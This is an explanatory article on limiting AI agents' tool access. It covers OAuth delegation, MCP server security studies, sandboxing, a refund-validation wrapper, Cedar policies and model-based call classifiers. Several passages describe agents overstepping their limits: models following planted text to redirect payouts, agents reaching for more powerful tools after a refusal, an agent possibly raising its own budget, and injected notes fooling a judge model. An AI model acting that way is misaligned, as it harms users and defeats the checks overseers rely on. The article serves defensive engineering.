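
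Credentials should also expire quickly. A token that expires after five minutes gives a thief little time to use it, even if nobody notices the theft.

A scope is an OAuth permission, such as `email.send`. Scopes are useful for removing whole kinds of action, and MiniScope, a research system, builds its permissions for agents on them. But they are usually too coarse to limit an agent to one refund, and the shop can't narrow a scope unless the service offers a narrower one.

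Two extensions of OAuth address this. Token Exchange records who is acting for whom. When the agent needs to pay a refund, the shop's program sends the customer's token and the agent's token to the authorization server, which issues tokens. The server checks whether this agent may act for this customer and returns a new token that names both. The other extension, Rich Authorization Requests, describes the permitted action in detail instead of using a broad scope. Together they could produce a token with these contents:

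```
{
  "sub": "customer_2086",
  "act": { "sub": "support_agent" },
  "aud": "refund_service",
  "exp": 1791374700,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "order_4471",
    "max_amount": "38.00"
  }]
}
```

The `sub` field names the customer, and `act` names the agent acting for them. `aud` names the one service that should accept the token, and `exp` is when the token expires, in seconds since 1970. The last field limits the token to a refund of at most $38 on order 4471. If the agent sends it with a request to refund order 5502, the refund service can detect the mismatch and refuse. The authorization server signs the token, so changing a field makes the token invalid.

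As Vuppala points out, neither standard specifies what a user may delegate. The shop has to decide that, and the service that receives the token has to enforce it. If the payment provider accepts only broad scopes, as many outside services do, the shop can put its own small refund service in front of it. The refund service holds the broad key and accepts only narrow tokens from the agent. In Vuppala's similar design for the access assistant, the assistant's connection can check who has access, while a separate service holds the permission to change it.

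### What the Salesloft Drift tokens could reach

A theft in August 2025 showed how much damage broad, long-lived tokens can do. Businesses had granted OAuth tokens to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to the company, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

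The thieves used the tokens between 8 and 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The thieves exported support cases, accounts, user records and sales opportunities, and searched for keys to other cloud services, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). The tokens were valid, so the thieves didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform (SecurityWeek, *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign*, 2025).

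Google's investigators found that the thieves had taken tokens for Drift's email connection as well as its Salesforce connection. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*).

Short lifetimes alone might not have stopped this theft, because the thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss more reliably. A sales chat agent may need to look up the customer it is talking to, but it has little reason to export every support case a company has received. Limits on volume would also have helped, because the thieves used permitted kinds of access on an enormous scale.

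No model made a bad decision in this case, and a perfectly behaved agent would have left its customers just as exposed. Larry Kovalsky, of the security company Netskope, calls the problem authority drift, meaning that an agent's access grows with each new connection and nobody reviews the total. He cites guidance that the US agencies CISA and NSA published with partner countries in May 2026. It tells organizations to list exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to update the list as the access changes.

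### How much access do ready-made tools have?

An inventory is harder to make when someone else wrote the tools. Many now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as a common way for agents to find and call tools. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, and any compatible agent can connect to it. The shop might use one server for its delivery company and another for its accounts.

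Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public tools on 19,388 MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over that period. The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a developer may install a server and use only some of its tools, or none. The count leaves out private tools.

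General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, which makes least privilege harder to apply. As Stein explains, a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and risk, whereas a browser can fetch a necessary file or malware through the same actions.

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP servers for sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438, system functions such as starting other programs in 1,237, and file functions in 613. These uses may be legitimate, since a weather tool, for example, has to contact a weather service. But MCP servers often run with all the rights of the user who installed them. About three quarters of the servers used none of the file functions in the scan, yet if installed in the usual way, they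 could still read the user's files. The scan skipped outside code libraries, so some of these servers may use files indirectly.

The shop can't take a tool's popularity as a sign of modest access. Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers behave more riskily, because they count 1,837 sensitive calls from servers with ten or fewer stars on GitHub, a sign of popularity. But 1,837 appears to be the number of servers with that few stars, since the totals in their table add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers. Of those 1,837 servers, 45% used system functions, compared with 91% of the 47 servers with 1,001 to 10,000 stars, possibly because popular tools do more.

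*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with some of the same researchers, examined whether servers check who is calling. The researchers judged authorization insecure in 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%). Some had no check, while others checked once, stored the result and then accepted calls from anyone who could reach the server. If a shop manager logged in to the second kind of server to do the accounts, the support agent could later call it with the manager's access, without a stolen password. The server would then be a confused deputy.

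Many servers also accept calls from the open internet. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live ones. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the servers without authentication that they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one gave anyone access to over 5,000 customer records. All 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could fully test had at least one flaw. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a higher share without OAuth, 380 of 414 servers, and found 687 tools for running operating system commands without a credential.

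MCP's history may explain some of this. Zhou and colleagues note that its first version, designed mainly for tools on the user's computer, didn't require remote servers to authenticate callers. OAuth became the required framework for remote connections in March 2025. In June 2025, a revision required servers to check that a token was meant for them, which is the purpose of the `aud` field in the refund token.

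None of these MCP studies compared each server's access with what its tasks needed, so the share with excessive access is unknown. They do show that the shop can't assume a ready-made tool is narrow or checks its callers. An approved server can also add tools in a later update, and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that almost all agent programs enable them automatically. The shop should therefore keep its own list of permitted tools and block the rest by default.

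### Confining a tool whose code is unknown

The shop can also limit what a tool's process can do, regardless of the tool's description. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or another program blocks certain actions. A file-system sandbox might let the delivery company's tool write to one temporary folder and read nothing else. A network sandbox might let it contact only the delivery company's domain. The network sandbox must also restrict name lookups, because the `ping` attack on Claude Code sent secrets out through one. Sandboxes can also reduce how often an agent has to ask a person for approval.

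One fixed sandbox around a whole server is often too strict for some calls and too loose for others. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, a Brown University project, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose sandbox rules that change with each call. Their example is a tool whose description says that it writes a file but omits that it also sends usage statistics over the network. That might be harmless when the tool is used on an open-source project, but not when it is used on a company's secret code.

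The method starts with an automatic analysis of the tool's code, which finds every place where the code could write a file or use the network and lists them in a summary called a synopsis. For the example tool, the synopsis would include the undisclosed network connection. The user's program receives the synopsis when it connects to the server, so it can apply rules to the tool without having the tool's code.

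A synopsis can't show which file the tool will write, because the model chooses the path later. The tool's developer therefore wraps each sensitive operation in a small sandbox. With every call, the user's program sends rules for that sandbox, such as "write only in this project's folder". The analysis also checks that the developer has wrapped every sensitive operation and hasn't altered the rules on the way. In a complete system, special hardware on the server would prove that the server is running the code the analysis examined.

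Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In the first, the agent saves a secret key in the wrong folder. The second uses the file tool with hidden statistics, and in the third, the agent publishes a project containing a secret key.

| Protection | Key in the wrong folder | Hidden statistics | Key published |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harm allowed | Harm allowed | Harm allowed |
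| One fixed sandbox | Harm blocked, but harmless version blocked too | Harm allowed | Harm allowed |
| Code analysis alone | Harm blocked, but harmless version blocked too | Harm blocked | Harm blocked |
| Analysis and sandbox for each call | Harm blocked | Harm blocked | Harm blocked |

Only the combined method blocked every harmful version and allowed every harmless one. The demonstration used six recorded sessions, and the researchers supplied the correct rules for each call. Choosing those rules automatically is a separate problem. The prototype also works only for tools written in Rust, whose strict structure makes code easier to analyze. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms with Python, the language most MCP servers used in earlier surveys cited by Stein.

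The method depends on suppliers changing their tools, so the shop can't yet apply it to a typical outside server. The shop can run that server in an ordinary sandbox today, but a rule that permits a whole domain can't allow reading while blocking writing on that site. The delivery company's tool could look up a parcel or cancel its delivery through the same permitted address.

### Offering a tool is not authorizing a call

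Most developers build agents on a framework, a library that handles the loop between the model and its tools, and they might expect it to check tool calls as well. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three widely used frameworks to see what happens after the model produces a call. The paper distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent can use at all, from authorization of each call, which determines whether a specific action may go ahead, such as a refund of a given amount to a given account.

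| Framework | What it limits by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The available tools and, usually, the form of their arguments | Whether the values are permitted |
| LlamaIndex | The available tools | Whether the values are permitted |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The available actions, within the permissions of the Stripe key | Whether this amount, customer or payment is permitted |

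All three had capability gating, but none authorized the values in each call by default. LangChain, for example, finds the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. A refund of $900 passes the same check as one of $9, because both are numbers. Developers can add human approval for calls, but LangChain doesn't include it by default.

In a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call of the kind a hijacked model might produce, an instruction to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain ran the call. ScopeGate, a checking program he wrote, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the merchant's approved list.

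He also tested how often models attempt such calls when planted text presents them as part of the task. On average, 12 cheaper models did so in 60.3% of trials and 15 leading ones in 18.9%, although individual models varied widely. A shop that handles thousands of messages a day has a financial reason to choose a cheaper model, which makes the missing check more important.

The audit is the work of one researcher, who uses it to introduce ScopeGate, a product he developed from that research. He didn't examine the private code on Stripe's servers, which may contain further checks. But anyone can inspect the code he did examine, and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph.

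A general-purpose framework can't know a shop's refund rules, so it is fair to let developers write them. But the framework should deny by default, refusing to run a payment until the developer has supplied a rule.

A narrow tool can do some of the checking itself. The rewritten `find_order` checks that the order belongs to the customer, whichever framework calls it. But the model still chooses the amount of a partial refund, and hiding `issue_refund` would also block legitimate refunds. The shop therefore has to check the amount before the payment runs.

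## How does a validator decide whether a tool call may run?

A validator must itself look up the facts behind a tool call, because it can't rely on the model to supply them. A shop that lets a model issue refunds, for example, can do this in a wrapper, a function that receives the model's call and is the only code that can reach the payment service.

### The refund wrapper, step by step

```
def run_refund(raw_call, session):
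    try:
        call = parse(raw_call)                       # 1
        call = normalize(call)                       # 2
        check_types_and_ranges(call)                 # 3
        check_policy(call, session)                  # 4
        with lock(call.order_id):
            check_live_state(call, session)          # 5
            check_budget_and_rate(call, session)     # 6
            call = save_as_pending(call, new_key())  # 7
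        result = execute(call)                       # 8
        reply = filter_output(result)                # 9
    except Refused as refusal:
        reply = refusal.message
    finally:
        write_log()                                  # 10
    return reply
```

If a check rejects the call, it raises `Refused`, and the wrapper skips the remaining steps and sends the model a message. If a check crashes for another reason, the program also stops before step 8, so no money moves.

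Suppose a customer paid $60 for order 6120 and the shop has refunded $25 for a broken cup. The customer reports a second broken item, and the model calls `issue_refund` with the order number and an amount of $40.

Parsing (step 1) turns the model's text into an object with named fields. The parser should reject a call that contains the same field twice. Some parsers keep the first of two `amount` fields and others keep the last, so a validator and a payment program with different parsers could read different amounts from the same call.

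Normalizing (step 2) puts each value into one standard form. The model might write `40`, `40.00` or `$40`, and the wrapper converts all three to 4,000 cents. This happens before the checks, so each rule only has to handle the standard form.

The type and range check (step 3) requires an order number made of digits and a whole number of cents above zero. The lower limit matters because a refund of minus $40 is below any maximum, and recording it would increase the amount the agent could refund next.

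Step 4 applies the shop's standing policy, such as whether this agent may issue refunds and how large each refund may be.

Step 5 reads the current order and payment records. It confirms that order 6120 belongs to the logged-in customer and that no other refund on it is pending. Then it applies this rule:

```
amount ≤ paid − refunded
```

Subtracting $25 from $60 leaves $35, so the wrapper rejects the request for $40 and returns the remaining amount to the model. The model then submits a call for $35, which passes.

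Without the lock, two requests for $35 that arrived together could both pass the check when only $35 was available, bringing total refunds to $95 on a $60 order. The lock makes the second request wait until the first is recorded as a pending refund, and the wrapper then refuses the second request.

Step 6 limits the total over many calls. A maximum for each refund doesn't stop someone from using the same false story to get refunds in fifty conversations. The shop might allow two refunds per conversation and $2,000 a day across all the agent's conversations. The wrapper has to track both totals, because the model has access only to the current conversation.

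Step 7 attaches an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. A payment service that supports such keys performs the action once and answers any repeat of the key with the first result. Suppose the service pays the $35 but its reply gets lost. After the timeout, the wrapper can't determine whether the payment went through, so it resends the request with the same key. The service returns the original receipt without paying again.

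The balance check alone would not always prevent a double payment. If the refund had been $10, paying it twice would have brought the total to $45, still below $60. The wrapper must also retry the call itself. If it passed the timeout on to the model, the model might make a new call, which would get a new key. The rule against a second refund while one is pending would block that call. Once the first refund is complete, only the budget limits a model that mistakenly asks for another $10.

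In step 8, the wrapper sends the saved object to the payment service. It must not send the model's original text instead, because the checks applied to the converted copy.

The output filter (step 9) passes the model only the fields it needs, leaving out card details and internal notes. Selecting fields is more reliable than searching the result for secrets. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) planted secrets in tool results, and their pattern-matching detector found only 87.5% of them.

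Some filters also scan results for prompt injections, but their accuracy varies widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested such detectors on harmless tool results and found that the share they wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to over 90%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of the results from a customer-service benchmark. The shop would have to test a detector on its own order records before relying on it.

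The log (step 10) should contain the original call, the converted call, the rule that decided it, the key and the result. Sigdel and Baral's wrapper logs the decision before it runs the tool and the outcome afterwards, so if the program crashes during a payment, the shop still has a record that it approved the payment.

### Why a valid call can still be wrong

Some model providers can guarantee that every tool call is valid JSON and matches the tool's schema, which prevents missing fields and wrong types. But the $40 refund on order 6120 matches the schema, and so does a refund on order 5502, which belongs to someone else. A schema can set a maximum for all refunds, but it can't compare a request with the customer's identity or an order's remaining balance, because neither is part of the call.

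*LEANGUARD* (2026) classifies the mistakes in the tool calls that its guard blocked. In customer-service tasks, 411 calls came too early, mostly because the agent hadn't yet authenticated the customer or read the record. Another 313 would have done something the policy prohibits outright, such as canceling a non-refundable ticket. Malformed calls were also common in a second benchmark that included attacks, so a schema check is still useful.

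Sigdel and Baral measured what each layer of checks adds. In 225 runs with simulated tools and no language model, they replayed recorded sequences of tool calls and altered 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid.

| Checks in force | Injected violations blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.6% |
| Schema only | 0% | 35.6% |
| Schema and a list of permitted tools | 0% | 35.6% |
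| Also argument rules and budgets | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| Also human approval and output redaction | 68.1% | 6.7% |

Schema checks should have scored above zero, since some of the altered calls had values of the wrong type. The benchmark may have counted only unsafe actions as violations, which would explain the zero. The drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller for real agents, because they can respond to a refusal by asking for a smaller amount and a replayed sequence can't. The drop does show that rules can block a lot of legitimate work if nobody plans for what happens after a refusal.

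Rules can also make an agent better at its job. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this in the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's tools check that a reservation exists but don't enforce the policy, so if the agent cancels a ticket against the policy, the tool still reports success. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failed runs ended with a wrong database and no error message.

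Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short programs that read the database before a change and either allow or reject it:

```
g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject
```

With the gates, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a second experiment with new random seeds. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. The agent handled this task correctly at most once in 16 runs without the gates and in all 16 runs with them, because the cancellation gate relied on the database and not on what the customer said.

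The larger model, gpt-5.2, also tried to make forbidden changes, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they ran the experiment only once, with five attempts per task.

Nearly all of the small model's gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right in all 161 of its rejections. A gate for baggage rules was right in only 2 of its 42 rejections, and the correct solution required the other 40 changes. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that rules can give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

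The gates also helped only where the tools lacked their own checks. In the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, success was slightly lower with gates (57.8%) than without them (62.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error that made one gate block corrected requests. If the shop writes its own refund service, it can put the balance rule there and avoid maintaining two versions of the rule.

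Reddy and colleagues let a call through if a gate crashed, so that a bug wouldn't block legitimate changes. That suits an experiment, but a shop that lets refunds through whenever its checking code fails is no longer following default deny.

### Writing the policy in Cedar

The shop could write all its rules as ordinary code inside the wrapper. Once there are dozens of them, it becomes hard to tell which calls they allow in combination. A policy language keeps the rules apart from the rest of the program and defines exactly how they combine. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. The shop's refund policy could look like this, with amounts in cents:

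```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"support",
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
    resource
) when {
    resource.owner == context.customer &&
    context.amount <= resource.paid - resource.refunded
};

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
    resource
) when { context.amount > 10000 };
```

The principal is the program making the request, the resource is the order, and the context holds other facts about the request. The first rule allows the support agent to refund a customer's own order up to the remaining balance. The second forbids any principal from issuing a refund above $100.

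Cedar first looks for a matching `forbid` rule and denies the request if it finds one. Otherwise it allows the request if at least one `permit` rule matches, and denies it if none does. A $150 refund on a $200 order matches both rules above, so Cedar denies it. The order of the rules makes no difference, and adding a `permit` rule for store credit can't accidentally cancel the $100 limit on refunds. AWS has used automated reasoning, in which a program constructs a mathematical proof, to show that Cedar's decision procedure has these properties.

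AWS's *Cedar overview* notes that the language is also simple enough for programs to analyze a policy. Such an analysis can cover every possible request, whereas ordinary tests try only some of them. For example, it can show whether any combination of rules would let the support agent refund another customer's order.

Cedar depends on the facts the wrapper gives it. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, each rule's result depends only on the principal, action, resource, context and tags of the current request. Cedar therefore keeps no running total of the day's refunds, so the wrapper has to count them and include the total in the context. The wrapper also has to fetch the order's current balance while it holds the lock. Otherwise, Cedar will apply the rules correctly but to outdated figures.

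With each decision, Cedar lists the rules that determined it and any rules it could not evaluate, for instance because a field was missing. Cedar can return "allow" even when it could not evaluate a rule. If that rule was the $100 limit, an excessive refund might go through, so the wrapper should refuse the call whenever Cedar reports an error. For the $40 request on order 6120, the list of deciding rules would be empty, because no rule matched and Cedar denied the request by default, so the wrapper has to work out that $35 is left and tell the model.

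Open Policy Agent is a widely used alternative with its own rule language, Rego, and research systems such as Progent have formats designed for agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarizes guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. The guidance recommends either Cedar or Open Policy Agent, and calls default deny at the tool call the most critical pattern for securing agents. AWS has an interest in recommending Cedar, its own language, but the advice to deny by default applies equally to a validator written in a hundred lines of ordinary code.

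### Flaws in published validators

A sound policy doesn't help if the wrapper applies it to the wrong thing. The makers of MCP publish reference servers to show other developers how to build tools, and security advisories for these servers describe several such mistakes, all of which have fixes.

The Filesystem server lets an agent use files only in certain folders. It checked a requested path by comparing the beginning of its text with the name of a permitted folder. A different folder could pass this check if its name began with the same characters, according to OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass* (2025). A second advisory, OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass via Prefix Matching* (2025), describes how a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, could lead from inside a permitted folder to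 a file outside it.

Normalizing the path before checking it fixes both problems. The program should follow every link to find the file's real location, then compare whole folder names. It should open the file at that location, since looking up the original path again might lead elsewhere.

The reference server for Git, which stores versions of code, had an option meant to limit it to one repository. MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) reports that the server didn't enforce this limit when later calls named a repository, so an agent could work on any other repository the server could reach. The fix resolves the paths of the allowed and requested repositories and compares them before every operation, as complete mediation requires.

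A month later, the same server had to be corrected again because it checked the repository but not the individual files to be added. According to GitLab, the developers fixed this by using Git's own command to add files, which already rejects files outside the repository. A validator has to check every argument that can name an object, and an existing check in a mature program is often safer than a new one.

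The reference server for the PostgreSQL database was supposed to provide read-only access. It ran the model's query inside a read-only transaction, in which the database blocks changes. But Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server accepted several SQL statements at once, so a query could end the transaction and then change data. The fix uses prepared statements, which accept only one statement at a time, and opens a new connection for each call so that one user's settings can't affect the next user's call.

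A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's release in November 2024, and Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025. The fix didn't protect people who installed the uncorrected package. Anthropic had withdrawn the server by August, but that package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

AWS made a related mistake in its own PostgreSQL server, which searched each query for forbidden commands. The list was incomplete, so a query could change data despite the read-only setting. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) advises users to install the corrected version, but describes a database account with minimal privileges as the strongest protection. If the account can only read, the database rejects every change, including those the filter misses. The same reasoning applies to filters that look for dangerous words in operating system commands.

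A program can also check one value and then use another. IBM's ContextForge, a gateway that connects agents to MCP tools, checked that a tool's web address didn't point to a computer inside the company's network, but only when someone registered the tool. The gateway stored the address by name, so a user with a low-privilege account could register a harmless address and later point the name to an internal computer (IBM, 2026). The next tool call then went to that computer without a new check.

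Checking again before each call shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it, because the program that makes the connection may look up the name again and get a different answer. According to comments in a gateway's source code, which OSV quotes, the full fix is for the program to look up the name once, check the resulting IP address, and connect to that same address. The equivalent in the refund wrapper is to pay from the saved object, not from the model's text.

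### Rules or a second model

Rules work when the shop can state a limit in terms of data it holds. It can't do that for "Refund only if the complaint is believable", so some developers have a second language model judge each call. The table shows error rates for rules alone, for rules backed by a model, and for the model-based classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the coding agent work without asking the user to approve each action.

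| Validator | Harmless calls blocked | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| AgentTrust, rules and a model | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude Code classifier | 0.4% | 17% |

The first two rows come from *AgentTrust* (2026), which ran both versions on the same 630 scenarios. The model judged only calls that the rules had not already blocked. It caught nearly all the harmful calls that the rules had missed, but it also more than doubled the false alarms.

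The third row comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which used different tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured missed calls on only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the 17% miss rate is a rough estimate. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

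Human reviewers may catch fewer dangerous commands than a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The company still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

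A model-based validator is also slower than fixed rules. AgentTrust's rules took about 2 milliseconds, while calls that went to the model took 1.6 seconds on average. *AgentBouncer* (2026) used a model to judge a coding agent's critical operations, which raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. An older system, AgentSentinel, called its model about 64 times per task and more than quadrupled both time and cost. In airline tasks, *NOMOS* (2026) found that having a model check every change added 74% to the running time, whereas a fixed rule took microseconds. A customer might not notice an extra second before a refund, but the same delay on every order lookup would add up.

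The more serious weakness is that planted text, such as an order note claiming that a manager has approved a full refund, can also fool the second model. For this reason, AgentDojo doesn't use a model as judge, and Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tool results, where injections usually arrive, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision.

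Because of this protection, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a query result from one the agent invented. A support agent's classifier designed the same way would not receive the order record, so it couldn't check that order 6120 has only $35 left. If the shop gave it the record, its input would also include whatever an attacker had written there. A rule avoids both problems because it reads the balance as a number and ignores the note.

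The available tests don't establish how much the classifier itself reduces injection. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 attacks on each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost no room for improvement. The attacks had also been optimized against an older model.

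Some systems use a model for only part of the decision. In *ActGov* (2026), the model labels facts, such as whether a recipient's address came from the user or from an untrusted email, and fixed rules then determine whether the call may run. Planted text could still cause a wrong label, but the model can't make exceptions to the rules. *BACGUARD* (2026), a guard for web applications, checks ownership against live data and uses a model for at most 12% of requests. It blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, but that result doesn't measure how many harmful ones it would miss.

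The shop should use rules to check ownership, balance and budget. A model could then look for suspicious stories among the refunds that the rules allow. It could send a case to a member of staff, but it could not approve a refund that a rule has refused. Claude Code follows a similar principle for some actions. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination.

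### Telling the agent why the wrapper refused

Agents often respond to an error by trying a more powerful tool, so a refusal should not look like a technical fault. If the wrapper answers the $40 request with "Error 500" or "Payment failed", the model has reason to try again or look for another way to pay. A better message would be:

```
{
  "status": "refused_by_policy",
  "reason": "Order 6120 has $35.00 left to refund. You requested $40.00.",
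  "options": ["Request $35.00 or less", "Pass the case to a colleague"],
  "retry_same_call": false
}
```

The status shows that the payment service is working and that the shop made a decision. The reason gives the figure the model needs to correct its request. Every option is within the agent's existing scope, so the model can continue without looking for more access. For a real timeout, the message should have a different status and include a note that the wrapper is already handling the retry.

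When Claude Code refuses a tool call, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Reddy and colleagues saw why such a limit is necessary when an agent kept running into the same gate in one airline task and failed all five attempts.

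Hints that help a developer can be risky to show to an agent. When a caller has used up its retries, Sigdel and Baral's system suggests adjusting the budget, and an agent that can edit its own settings might do so. The shop can keep such advice out of the model's view by putting it in the log for its developers.

A refusal can also reveal too much. If the agent asks about order 5502 and the wrapper replies that it belongs to another customer, someone could use the agent to find out which order numbers exist. The wrapper should give the same reply as it would for an order that doesn't exist. A message that a refund exceeds the $100 limit may prompt the agent to split a $150 refund into two payments of $75. The shop can prevent this by applying the limit to the total refunded on an order, so that the second payment fails.

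How much the wording matters is still unknown. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons their gates gave may explain some of the improvement in their experiment, and they didn't compare those reasons with a bare refusal.

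## Can permissions be worked out separately for each task?

A fixed set of permissions has to cover every job the shop's support agent might do, so it allows more than any single job needs. Researchers have tried to fit permissions to the task by calculating them from the agent's plan, hiding tools until a step needs them, and having a language model write a policy from the user's request.

### Calculating the smallest set of scopes

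*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing permissions as an optimization problem. It starts from OAuth scopes, whose documentation lists the methods each scope allows, such as reading or deleting an email. It then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more.

When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the methods it intends to call. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that allows all of them. A scope's cost is the number of methods it allows. Suppose the shop's order platform had three scopes, none of which fully contained another, and the agent's plan for a refund had two calls:

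| Scope | Methods allowed | Allows `find_order` | Allows `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders.read` | 6 | Yes | No |
| `payments.write` | 5 | No | Yes |
| `support` | 8 | Yes | Yes |

Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ stand for the three scopes in that order, with the value 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then:

```
minimize    6x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃
subject to  x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1      (some scope allows find_order)
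            x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1      (some scope allows issue_refund)
            each x is 0 or 1
```

This is an integer linear program, which standard software solves quickly at this size. The answer is `support` alone, for a total of 8. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would select the other two scopes, for a total of 11. The difference matters in real services such as Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 methods have scopes on more than one branch of the hierarchy.

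The program adds up the number of methods each permission allows, so it counts shared methods twice. If `orders.read` and `payments.write` had four methods in common, together they would allow only seven, fewer than `support`, but the program would count eleven and choose `support`.

MiniScope prompts the user to approve the scopes and then checks each call against them. It attaches the user's real credential only to calls that pass, so the agent never holds it. But within an approved scope, a hijacked agent can call any method with any arguments, so the shop still needs its validator.

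### Ten applications and six connectors

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom, each with 32 to 247 methods. A language model wrote the requests, some of which needed a single method and others several methods across three applications. For comparison, they gave five models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked for the least privilege each plan needed.

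The proprietary models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the optimal set in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. When the proprietary models were wrong, they usually granted too much access, although they often granted too little in the two Outlook applications. They did worst on deep hierarchies such as Google Calendar's and on plans that covered several applications. On those plans, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more methods on average than MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed more than twice as many.

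An answer is "optimal" here if it has the same cost as MiniScope's own answer. The test therefore shows that models make mistakes in this calculation, but it can't show that a low cost means low risk.

The calculation added at most 7% to the running time. For plans across several applications, the time rose from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. These times don't include the wait for the user's approval. Using GPT-5 also cost about six cents more per request.

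MiniScope can also audit permissions that someone else has chosen. Zhu and colleagues compared what ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with what their listed functions needed, and found six that requested too much as of December 2025:

| Connector | Methods allowed by the request | Methods allowed by MiniScope's set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
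| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were advertised as read-only, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's Drive connector also had excess permissions, which came from an optional scope.

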